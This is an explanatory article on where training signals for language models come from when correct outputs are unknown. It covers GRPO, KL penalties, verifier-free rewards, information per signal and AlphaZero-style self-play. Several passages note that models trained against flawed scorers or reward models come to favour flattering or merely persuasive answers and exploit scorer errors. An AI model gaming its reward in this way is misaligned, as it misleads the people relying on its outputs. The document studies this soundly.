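# Sources of training signal for language models when correct outputs are not known in advance

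## Targets, scores and three ways an answer can be unknown

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps, and the training signal determines the direction of each adjustment. For most of a model's training, this signal comes from existing text. The model predicts the next word in a sentence that a person wrote, and the person's actual word determines how good the prediction was. But developers also want models to do things that nobody has written down yet, such as proving an unproved theorem or diagnosing a new patient. There is then no correct output to copy, so the signal has to come from people's judgements, a mechanical check, another model or the model itself.

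### What a model outputs and what an update changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Researchers call that distribution the policy, and they call one complete answer sampled from it during training a rollout.

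The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. For a chosen output, the training software computes how a tiny increase in each parameter would change that output's probability. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of the other outputs falls by the same amount. This procedure hardly varies between training methods. The methods differ in which outputs they make more or less likely, and by how much.

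A target is a specific output to make more probable. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the target is "Canberra", and the update raises the probability of "Canberra" no matter what the model would have answered. The cross-entropy loss measures how far that probability is from 1. A score is a number assigned to an output the model has already produced. If the model writes "Sydney" and gets 0, the update can lower the probability of "Sydney", but the score doesn't identify "Canberra" as the correct answer.

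The distinction is old. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, has a section titled "Evaluation Versus Instruction". According to *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of university lecture notes, instructive feedback indicates the correct action regardless of the action taken, while evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken. So a score can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes.

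However, a score is easier to supply than a target. A person can rate a poem without being able to write one. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training models from human feedback, adds that scores apply to the whole response instead of token by token, and also show which responses to avoid, which targets do not do directly.

Scores are useful even where part of the answer is known. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses about 17,000 mathematics problems, each with an integer answer. The integer is known, but the reasoning that leads to it is not known in a form the model could usefully copy. So the system scores a rollout 1 if its final answer matches the integer and −1 otherwise, and leaves the reasoning to the model.

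### Learning from scores

A lone score of 0.7 is hard to use. It is good news if the model's other attempts at the same prompt earn 0.4, and bad news if they earn 0.9. Reinforcement learning, which is training that tries to raise a score (the reward), therefore needs something to compare each reward with. A popular and simple choice is the average over several attempts. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works like this:

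1. Sample a group of rollouts for one prompt.
2. Give each rollout a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Change the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and four rollouts, two of which reach the right answer, 408. The average reward is 0.5.

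| Rollout's answer | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.5 | more probable |
| 398 | 0 | −0.5 | less probable |
| 418 | 0 | −0.5 | less probable |
| 408 | 1 | +0.5 | more probable |

In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $G$ rollouts, $r_i$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r_i-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

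where $\bar r$ is the group average and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y_i$ more probable. This is a policy-gradient update. Subtracting the average does not turn the update away from its expected direction. It removes noise: without it, rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 would push both rollouts up, and the luck of which outputs happened to come up would decide much of the result.

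Full GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the probabilities, and it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1. The division has a larger effect in lopsided groups. A single success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas each success in an evenly split group gets 1. The RLHF Book describes a variant that omits the division but learns less from hard problems where only one attempt in many succeeds.

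Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the correct answer, 408, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out, the update reinforces the errors along with the answer. Updates must be averaged over many rollouts and prompts to favor the steps that tend to help.

If all four rollouts earn 1, the average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all four earn 0, so a problem far beyond the model provides no more signal than one it has mastered. The rewards provide a signal only when they differ within a group, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

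This became a practical problem in the *DAPO* runs. The share of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept growing, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. The system samples 16 rollouts for each prompt, discards the prompts where all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50% after this filter was added as the last of several changes.

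Filtering takes computation, though. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure on a problem the model solves with probability $p$. The number is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 when $p$ is 0.5, about 100 when $p$ is 0.01, and about 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001.

### Staying close to the starting model

Raising a reward as far as it will go is risky when the reward is only a stand-in for what developers want. A common precaution is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed reference model, which is usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

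$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy $\pi$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same outputs. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical and positive otherwise. $\beta$ weights the divergence relative to the reward.

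Unusually for machine learning, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of an output is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this distribution, $\pi^{*}$, maximizes the objective by rearranging the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

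$\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is held to its starting probabilities. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the correct answer a probability of about 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 99.6%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest reward, however unlikely they were at the start.

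Under this formula, an output that the reference model gives probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two outputs with the same reward keep the same probability ratio, so if all rewards are equal, as with the four identical scores above, the policy does not change. Errors in the reward also enter the exponent. If a scorer overrates some kind of flattering answer by 0.2, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that answer against an equally good one rise by a factor of about seven.

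The solution describes where training would end up with unlimited sampling. A real run never reinforces an output it never samples, however much weight the formula gives that output. The RLHF Book also reports that many recent training setups for reasoning models switch off the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. *DAPO* drops the penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from that point. Dropping it is easier to defend when the reward is a comparison with a known integer, but it removes a safeguard when the reward can be fooled.

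### Three kinds of unknown answer

All of this takes the reward as given. How anyone could compute one depends on the way in which the answer is unknown.

A machine can check some answers that nobody knows in advance, and a proof of an open conjecture is the clearest example. Bernhard Riemann hypothesised in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. For 167 years nobody could have supplied a proof as a target. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released it only as source code for Lean, a proof assistant that lets a computer check every step.

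One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four machine checks of his own with no errors, while his 265-page guide for human readers was still a working draft. A machine check can therefore be conclusive before people have understood the proof. But a model trained on such checks learns nothing when all its attempts fail, because every attempt scores zero.

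Other answers exist as facts but are slow or expensive to find out. A laboratory culture or a biopsy could settle whether a patient has tuberculosis, but a training run with 512 prompts in each batch, as in *DAPO*, would need 512 such tests per batch. Next year's inflation figure will be free, but the forecaster has to wait for it. Old cases with confirmed outcomes help where they exist. Where they do not, developers may be tempted to ask a doctor whether the diagnosis sounds right and use that opinion as the reward. The doctor's opinion is usually correct, but when it is not, the model is trained to match the opinion instead of the fact.

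A request for an essay has no single correct output. A hundred different essays on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre could all be excellent, and making one of them the target would lower the probability of the other ninety-nine. A reader can still prefer one essay to another, but no test could show that reader to be mistaken; other readers can only disagree. Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online textbook on training with checkable rewards. That is fair for an essay as a whole, though a program can count its words and look up its quotations.

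Changing the form of the output can move a task from one group to another. If the proof of the same theorem is written in English prose, an expert needs weeks to read it, which makes the task more like the diagnosis. *DAPO* moved problems the other way by using a language model to rewrite questions whose answers were awkward expressions such as $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, so that the answer became the integer $a+b+c$, which a simple rule can compare.

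### Where a score can come from

Researchers have tried seven main substitutes for a known answer.

- People can read two outputs and pick the better one, which puts their judgement into the signal along with their blind spots.
- A reward model, fitted to many such choices, predicts what people would pick among outputs that nobody has read.
- A grader is a language model that scores outputs on instruction, often against a rubric (a list of written criteria), so the information comes from its own training and from whoever wrote the criteria.
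- A verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, applies fixed rules and needs nobody's opinion once someone has stated the problem correctly.
- The model's own confidence, or the answer that most of its rollouts give, can stand in for the truth, although no new fact about the world enters that way.
- Judges who know less than the model can still supply a useful signal if following an argument is easier than coming up with the answer.
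- In self-play, one copy of the model writes problems and another solves them, which yields an endless supply of questions and leaves open how to score the solutions.

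## Why next-token prediction needs a known target

In ordinary training on text, the text itself supplies the target, which is the token that actually came next. The training formula has one place for this token and can't be computed without it. The seven substitutes are meant to replace it when it isn't known.

### The loss and its gradient

A language model first computes a number $z_j$, called a logit, for each token $j$ in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

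$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Suppose the text continues with token $k$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to $k$:

$$L=-\log p_k=-z_k+\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The loss is zero if $p_k$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p_k$ approaches zero. To reduce it, the training software needs its gradient, which is how much $L$ changes when each logit rises slightly. The term $-z_k$ contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the target and nothing otherwise. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is just $p_j$. So

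$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=k]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted probability minus 1 for the target, and the predicted probability for everything else. Training moves the logits the opposite way, so the target's logit rises and all the others fall.

If a model assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens in its vocabulary, A, B and C, and the target is C, the loss is 2.30. The gradient with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's entry, which gives (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). A gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. B's probability rises slightly even though its logit falls, because A's logit falls further. Real training adjusts the parameters that produce the logits, but the target affects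 those parameters only by determining which entry of this gradient has 1 subtracted.

### Taking the target away

Now suppose that nobody knows which token should come next. The software could sample a token from the model and use that as the target. The gradient then depends on which token comes up:

| Sampled token | Chance of sampling it | Gradient on A | Gradient on B | Gradient on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
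| A | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are no accident of the numbers. Token $j$ comes up with probability $p_j$, so the average of $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is $p_j$, and the expected gradient is $p_j-p_j=0$. The same holds for whole answers and for every parameter in the model:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

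Reinforcement learning does the same thing when every output earns the same reward. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) compares the next-token loss with the policy gradient and concludes that, without rewards, a model's own samples contain no useful signal for improving at a task.

Even when the expected gradient is zero, each sample still changes the model, and over many steps these changes can add up to a long drift in no particular direction. The zero average also depends on using fresh samples, drawn at the model's actual probabilities, and keeping all of them. If a program discards the samples that fail a test, the average is no longer zero, and the test supplies the direction. The result rules out getting a direction from sampling alone, but it does not rule out any substitute for a target.

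The software could instead always use the model's most probable token as the target. With A as the target, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and one step changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.08. Further steps push A's probability towards 1. If C was the right answer, the first step made it less likely, and repeating the step on this prompt alone will never put C ahead of A.

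Training a model on its own most likely answer can still be useful. If that answer is right, a model that used to give it 70% of the time will give it almost always. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can change which answer is most likely on another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found that repeated training of this kind succeeds when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it does not.

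### The argument and two objections

These results support a short argument:

1. The cross-entropy loss has no value until someone names a token.
2. In training on text, the token comes from a record of what somebody wrote.
3. No record holds the answer to an unsolved problem.
4. So next-token prediction has no target for that answer.

A model can produce a correct answer that no existing text contains, but next-token prediction on existing text cannot reinforce that answer over a wrong one.

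Training text contains what people wrote, and some of it is false. One might therefore object that training has never relied on correct answers, so lacking them should not make it break down.

The loss only requires the next token to be known, whether or not it is true. If a third of the texts that name Australia's capital name Sydney, the loss is lowest when the model answers "Sydney" a third of the time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by simulating experts who each knew a fixed share of a set of invented facts and held false versions of the rest. They trained a small model on paragraphs written by these simulated experts. When they sampled from the model at its actual probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The objection is therefore right about the data, but it makes the problem larger, because even for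 solved problems the known target is what a text says, which is true only where the writer was right.

A more serious objection is that a model can outperform the people it imitates. The best-known demonstration is *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to continue transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out players rated above a cap. The models saw only moves and results. With a cap of 1000 or 1300, they reached a rating of about 1500 against the chess engine Stockfish.

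The models outscored the best of the experts they were trained on only at a very low temperature, which makes a model pick the most probable token almost every time. In the study's idealised setting, this gain is impossible at ordinary sampling, because a model that minimises cross-entropy reproduces the average of its experts' move probabilities. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best of them. Low temperature replaces the average with something like a majority vote, so if weak players blunder in different ways, the sound move still gets the most votes.

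The model with a rating cap of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a noisy version of a 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

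Abreu and colleagues later studied the limits of this effect. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 give various wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common. When many experts share a misconception, this no longer holds, and a model can do better than its sources only if people write more often about what they know well. The study also describes composition, in which a model combines facts from two experts to reach a conclusion that neither could reach alone.

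The third premise therefore needs care, because an answer missing from every individual record can still be recoverable from many records together. But voting returns the answer most writers converge on, so it won't produce the solution to an unsolved problem, which nobody has written down yet. Although a model may reach such a solution by composition, the loss still contains nothing that would score the new combination. The gain from low temperature also comes when people use the model, after training has ended. Training on those outputs as targets would repeat the favourite-token update.

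### Rewards for predicting text that already exists

Several recent methods that apply reinforcement learning to plain text still need a target, which they take from the text, although they are described as needing no labels.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting what came next at a given position in a text. The model made eight attempts, and each earned a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the real continuation and 0 otherwise. On the hardest positions in held-out mathematical text, the trained model predicted 23.75% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.43% for the starting model predicting without reasoning first.

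This modest test used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions as training text and started from a model that already had some reasoning ability. Before training, that model scored only 1.41% on the hard positions when it had to reason before predicting, so some of the training probably went toward learning an unfamiliar task format.

The method adds a signal for the reasoning to ordinary training. As in *DAPO*, the reward depends only on the end result, not on how the model reaches it.

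Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made this reward continuous. If $w$ is the token that really came next, $h$ the text before it and $c$ the model's thought, the reward is

$$r(c)=\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid h,c)}{\bar p(w\mid h)}$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. A thought that doubles the probability of the real token earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A thought that makes it less likely earns a negative reward.

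On a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the method raised the average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 for ordinary next-token training on the same data. Nearly all of this advantage came from the science questions; the mathematics scores differed by only one point. Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method stayed ahead when they equalised the computation by giving ordinary training 35 times as much data.

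Later variants change the unit of prediction or the choice of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment, such as a sentence, and uses a second model to judge whether the prediction matches the real segment in meaning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning only on the tokens that matter most for reasoning and trains on the rest in the ordinary way. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the idea to models that run the same layers repeatedly. He and colleagues group such methods under "unsupervised" training because no human labels the data, but they also note that the text provides a latent ground truth, independent of the model's own state. An unsolved problem has no existing solution text to provide that ground truth.

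### "Verifier-free" does not mean answer-free

Another family of methods starts from questions with reference answers and removes the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output matches the reference. In VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, training works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$.
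2. The software appends the reference answer $a^*$ in place of the model's own.
3. The reward is $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$, the probability that the model gives to the reference answer after that reasoning.

If exactly one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average result of a pass/fail check. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 30% of the time earns 0.3 every time, instead of 1 in about three samples out of ten and 0 in the rest. This removes the randomness of sampling the answer from the update. Training with this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. The same model reached 65.9% when a separate verifier model supplied the reward.

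Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. This limit makes sense because a model that gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.00003. Even for short answers, small differences in token probabilities can change the product a lot. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which hardly differ, but the second product is five times larger. They reward the mean instead, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, and subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning. A third method, NOVER, ranks attempts by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reference answer on average per token. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that NOVER adds a bonus for shorter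 reasoning only when the prediction also improves.

Probability rewards can be better than the checker they replace at comparing an output with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, reports how well three kinds of reward separated right from wrong answers on general questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLPR's reward scored about 0.90, a model verifier 0.69 and a rule-based verifier 0.61. According to the review, probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads to "1.6" may earn very little. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to fix this by measuring how probable the reference becomes after the model's own answer, so that an equivalent answer earns credit.

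VeriFree, NOVER and RLPR still need someone to supply a reference answer. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three methods train the model to raise the probability of the ground-truth answer $a^*$ given its reasoning. The reward cannot be computed without $a^*$, just as the cross-entropy loss cannot be computed without the target $k$.

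A reference answer is not always enough, either. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared several of these rewards on long answers, including mathematical proofs. The model learned almost nothing from rewards based on the probability of the whole answer, because that probability was practically zero. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability worked, but only as well as ordinary training on the reference answers, and the model's reasoning shrank until it almost disappeared.

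### How much information each signal can carry

Targets and pass/fail scores also differ in how much they can teach per example. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Learning that the right answer is one to which the model gave probability $p$ provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a surprising target carries a lot. Learning only whether an attempt passed provides, on average,

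$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is now the chance of success. This never exceeds 1.

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from being given the answer | Average bits from pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

A pass/fail score gives a model the least information on tasks where it has the most to learn. Next-token training provides a target at every token, while a pass/fail score arrives only at the end, so the gap in information per token grows with output length. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum information from next-token training at about 16 bits per token at the start and roughly 3 bits per token for most of the run. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens,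 and on the longest tasks perhaps less than one bit per million.

The essay cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. It adds that a score with partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth more than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little, whereas success or failure at a task nearly always matters.

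Experiments support the claims that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information and that those bits are valuable. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which can provide at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. A small add-on to a frozen model should have room for that much information, and an add-on with 3 million parameters did match training of the full 8-billion-parameter model.

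Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) to adapt a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83%. They argue that worked solutions mix useful steps with incidental wording, and that the loss doesn't distinguish between them, so a tiny add-on lacks the capacity to learn both. The size of the gain is less certain, because another evaluation quoted in the paper puts the model at 88% before this training.

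*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that reinforcement learning supplies few bits but that all of them concern the task, whereas most of the bits in next-token training concern something else. This would explain why a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on one kind of problem. It would also explain why the method needs a strong starting model, because a few bits can adjust skills that are nearly in place but cannot teach a language from scratch.

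The essay assumes that the reward is exactly what developers want. That assumption is hard to meet when nobody knows the answer in advance. A judge's mistaken verdict also carries up to one bit, and the model learns from it as readily as from a correct one.

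## Why winning is a clean signal in games and not in text

Nobody knows the correct move for most positions in chess or Go, so a program learning these games has no correct answers to train on for those positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero still learned to beat the strongest programs in both games by playing against itself. This is a form of competitive selection, which means comparing models or outputs and reinforcing or keeping the winner. It seems natural to try training a language model against a copy of itself in the same way.

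### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, together with a value $v$, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, training starts from random parameters and repeats a loop:

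1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations and records what share of them began with each move.
2. It picks a move according to those shares, plays it, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
3. The program applies the rules to the final position, which gives the result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. An update changes the network to predict $z$ better and to favour the moves that the search favoured.
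5. The updated network plays the next games.

With $p$ for the network's move probabilities and $\pi$ for the shares from the search, the loss is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss used in next-token prediction, but its target is the share of search simulations spent on each move instead of the recorded token. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the search spends 15%, 10% and 75% of its simulations on them. The gradient on the logits is $p-\pi$, or (0.55, 0.10, −0.65), so gradient descent makes the third move more probable.

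AlphaZero has a target for every move, which it computes instead of looking up. It can do this because the rules determine where each move leads and which final positions are wins.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go. In the full evaluation a year later, summarised in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the program won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go.

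After each round of training in AlphaGo Zero, the new version played the current best version and replaced it only if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this step and kept updating one network. So the method needs a reliable result for each game, but it doesn't need to select a best version.

### Five premises behind self-play

Self-play works in these games because several things hold at once:

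1. The rules determine the winner at almost no cost. A short program can recognise checkmate, so 44 million games need no human referee.
2. The result does not depend on any player's opinion. If the network expects to win with $v=0.9$ and then loses, $z$ is −1 and the update corrects the network.
3. Winning is the goal itself. A player that wins more often against all opponents is a better player, by definition.
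4. An equal opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%. A decisive game then carries close to the maximum of one bit.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a solution: a strategy for each side that guarantees at least a fixed average result, whatever the opponent does.

The last premise gives self-play a solution to approach, but not every form of self-play approaches it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always trains to beat the latest opponent cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors, but one that trains against the average of all past opponents approaches the solution, which is to choose each move with equal probability.

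### Two models answer one question

Suppose two language models are asked why the lower leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow. One answer gives overwatering as the cause, and the other gives a lack of nitrogen. Both causes are common, and both answers are well written.

The two texts alone can't establish which diagnosis is right. As with a medical diagnosis, a test would be too slow and expensive to run for every comparison, so a gardener, a third model or the two models themselves must pick the winner. In AlphaZero's terms, training would have a predicted outcome $v$ but no actual outcome $z$, so it would not correct an error shared by the judge and the players.

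In text, the answer that wins a comparison may also fail to achieve the user's goal, whereas in chess checkmate is the goal. A gardener may prefer the nitrogen answer because it comes with a neat feeding schedule, and the plant may still die.

An equal opponent is easy to find, but it helps less than in chess. Two copies of one model will each win about half of their comparisons even if the judge picks at random, so an even score does not show that the results are informative. Copies also often give the same answer. If a model names overwatering as the cause 90% of the time, two copies name the same cause in 82% of pairs. In those pairs the judge can only choose between wordings, and one answer wins even if both are wrong.

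Developers can make a comparison between two models' answers zero-sum by giving 1 to the answer a judge prefers and −1 to the other. The solution of that game is whatever the judge is least likely to reject, which may be the truth or may just be persuasive. Preferences can also be circular, so that no single answer beats all the others. The two models might also do better by combining their answers. For example, if they give different diagnoses for a sick plant, it could have both problems. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) points out that most language tasks are partly or fully cooperative.

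The most important of the five premises are that the result is easy to obtain, independent, and matched to the goal, because this result provides the information. The other two, an equal opponent and a zero-sum structure, make learning from that information more efficient and more stable, but they can't replace it.

### A contest with a known continuation

Language models can compete cleanly at predicting text because no judge's taste is involved. Both models see the first half of a page that is new to them, and the one with the lower cross-entropy loss on the second half wins. If model A gives the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/4 and model B gives them 1/8, their losses are 1.39 and 2.08 nats per token, so A wins.

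But the software needs the second half of the page to compute these losses, and anyone who has that text can train on it directly. The contest can help choose between models, but it adds nothing to the training signal. Nobody can run it on a question without a known answer.

### Karpathy's Go players and "ChatGPT-Zero"

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, used Go to criticise how developers trained chatbots. He imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on human preferences, as The Decoder reported in *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*. People would pick the board position they preferred from each pair they were shown. About 100,000 such choices would train a reward model, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the model scored highly.

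Karpathy called such a reward model "just a vibe check", in a passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The reward model measures what looks good to people, and a model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its errors. The 100,000 choices also carry at most 100,000 bits, whereas the results alone of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go could supply about 200 times as many. Those games also cover the positions that the current player reaches, while a fixed set of human choices becomes outdated as play improves.

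The thought experiment is persuasive because a game of Go has a clear winner, so relying on impressions instead is plainly worse. Karpathy saw no equivalent result for text. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale.

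The gap between games and text has since narrowed for tasks whose outputs can be checked by something like a rule. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as models whose reasoning improved dramatically through reinforcement learning on outcomes, which are mostly answers to mathematics problems and results of program tests. Karpathy's Java example can also be checked, because a computer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they print. His objection still holds for summaries and jokes, which have no such rule.

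Sceptics in online discussions argued more broadly that there could be no "ChatGPT-Zero", a language model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and needed no human games. They said that a language model trained on its own better outputs receives no new facts about the world and only learns to reach its best existing answer faster. In their view, the gains stop after two or three rounds, partly because a model that produces only its better outputs can no longer rank them by quality. They made an exception for niches such as theorem proving.

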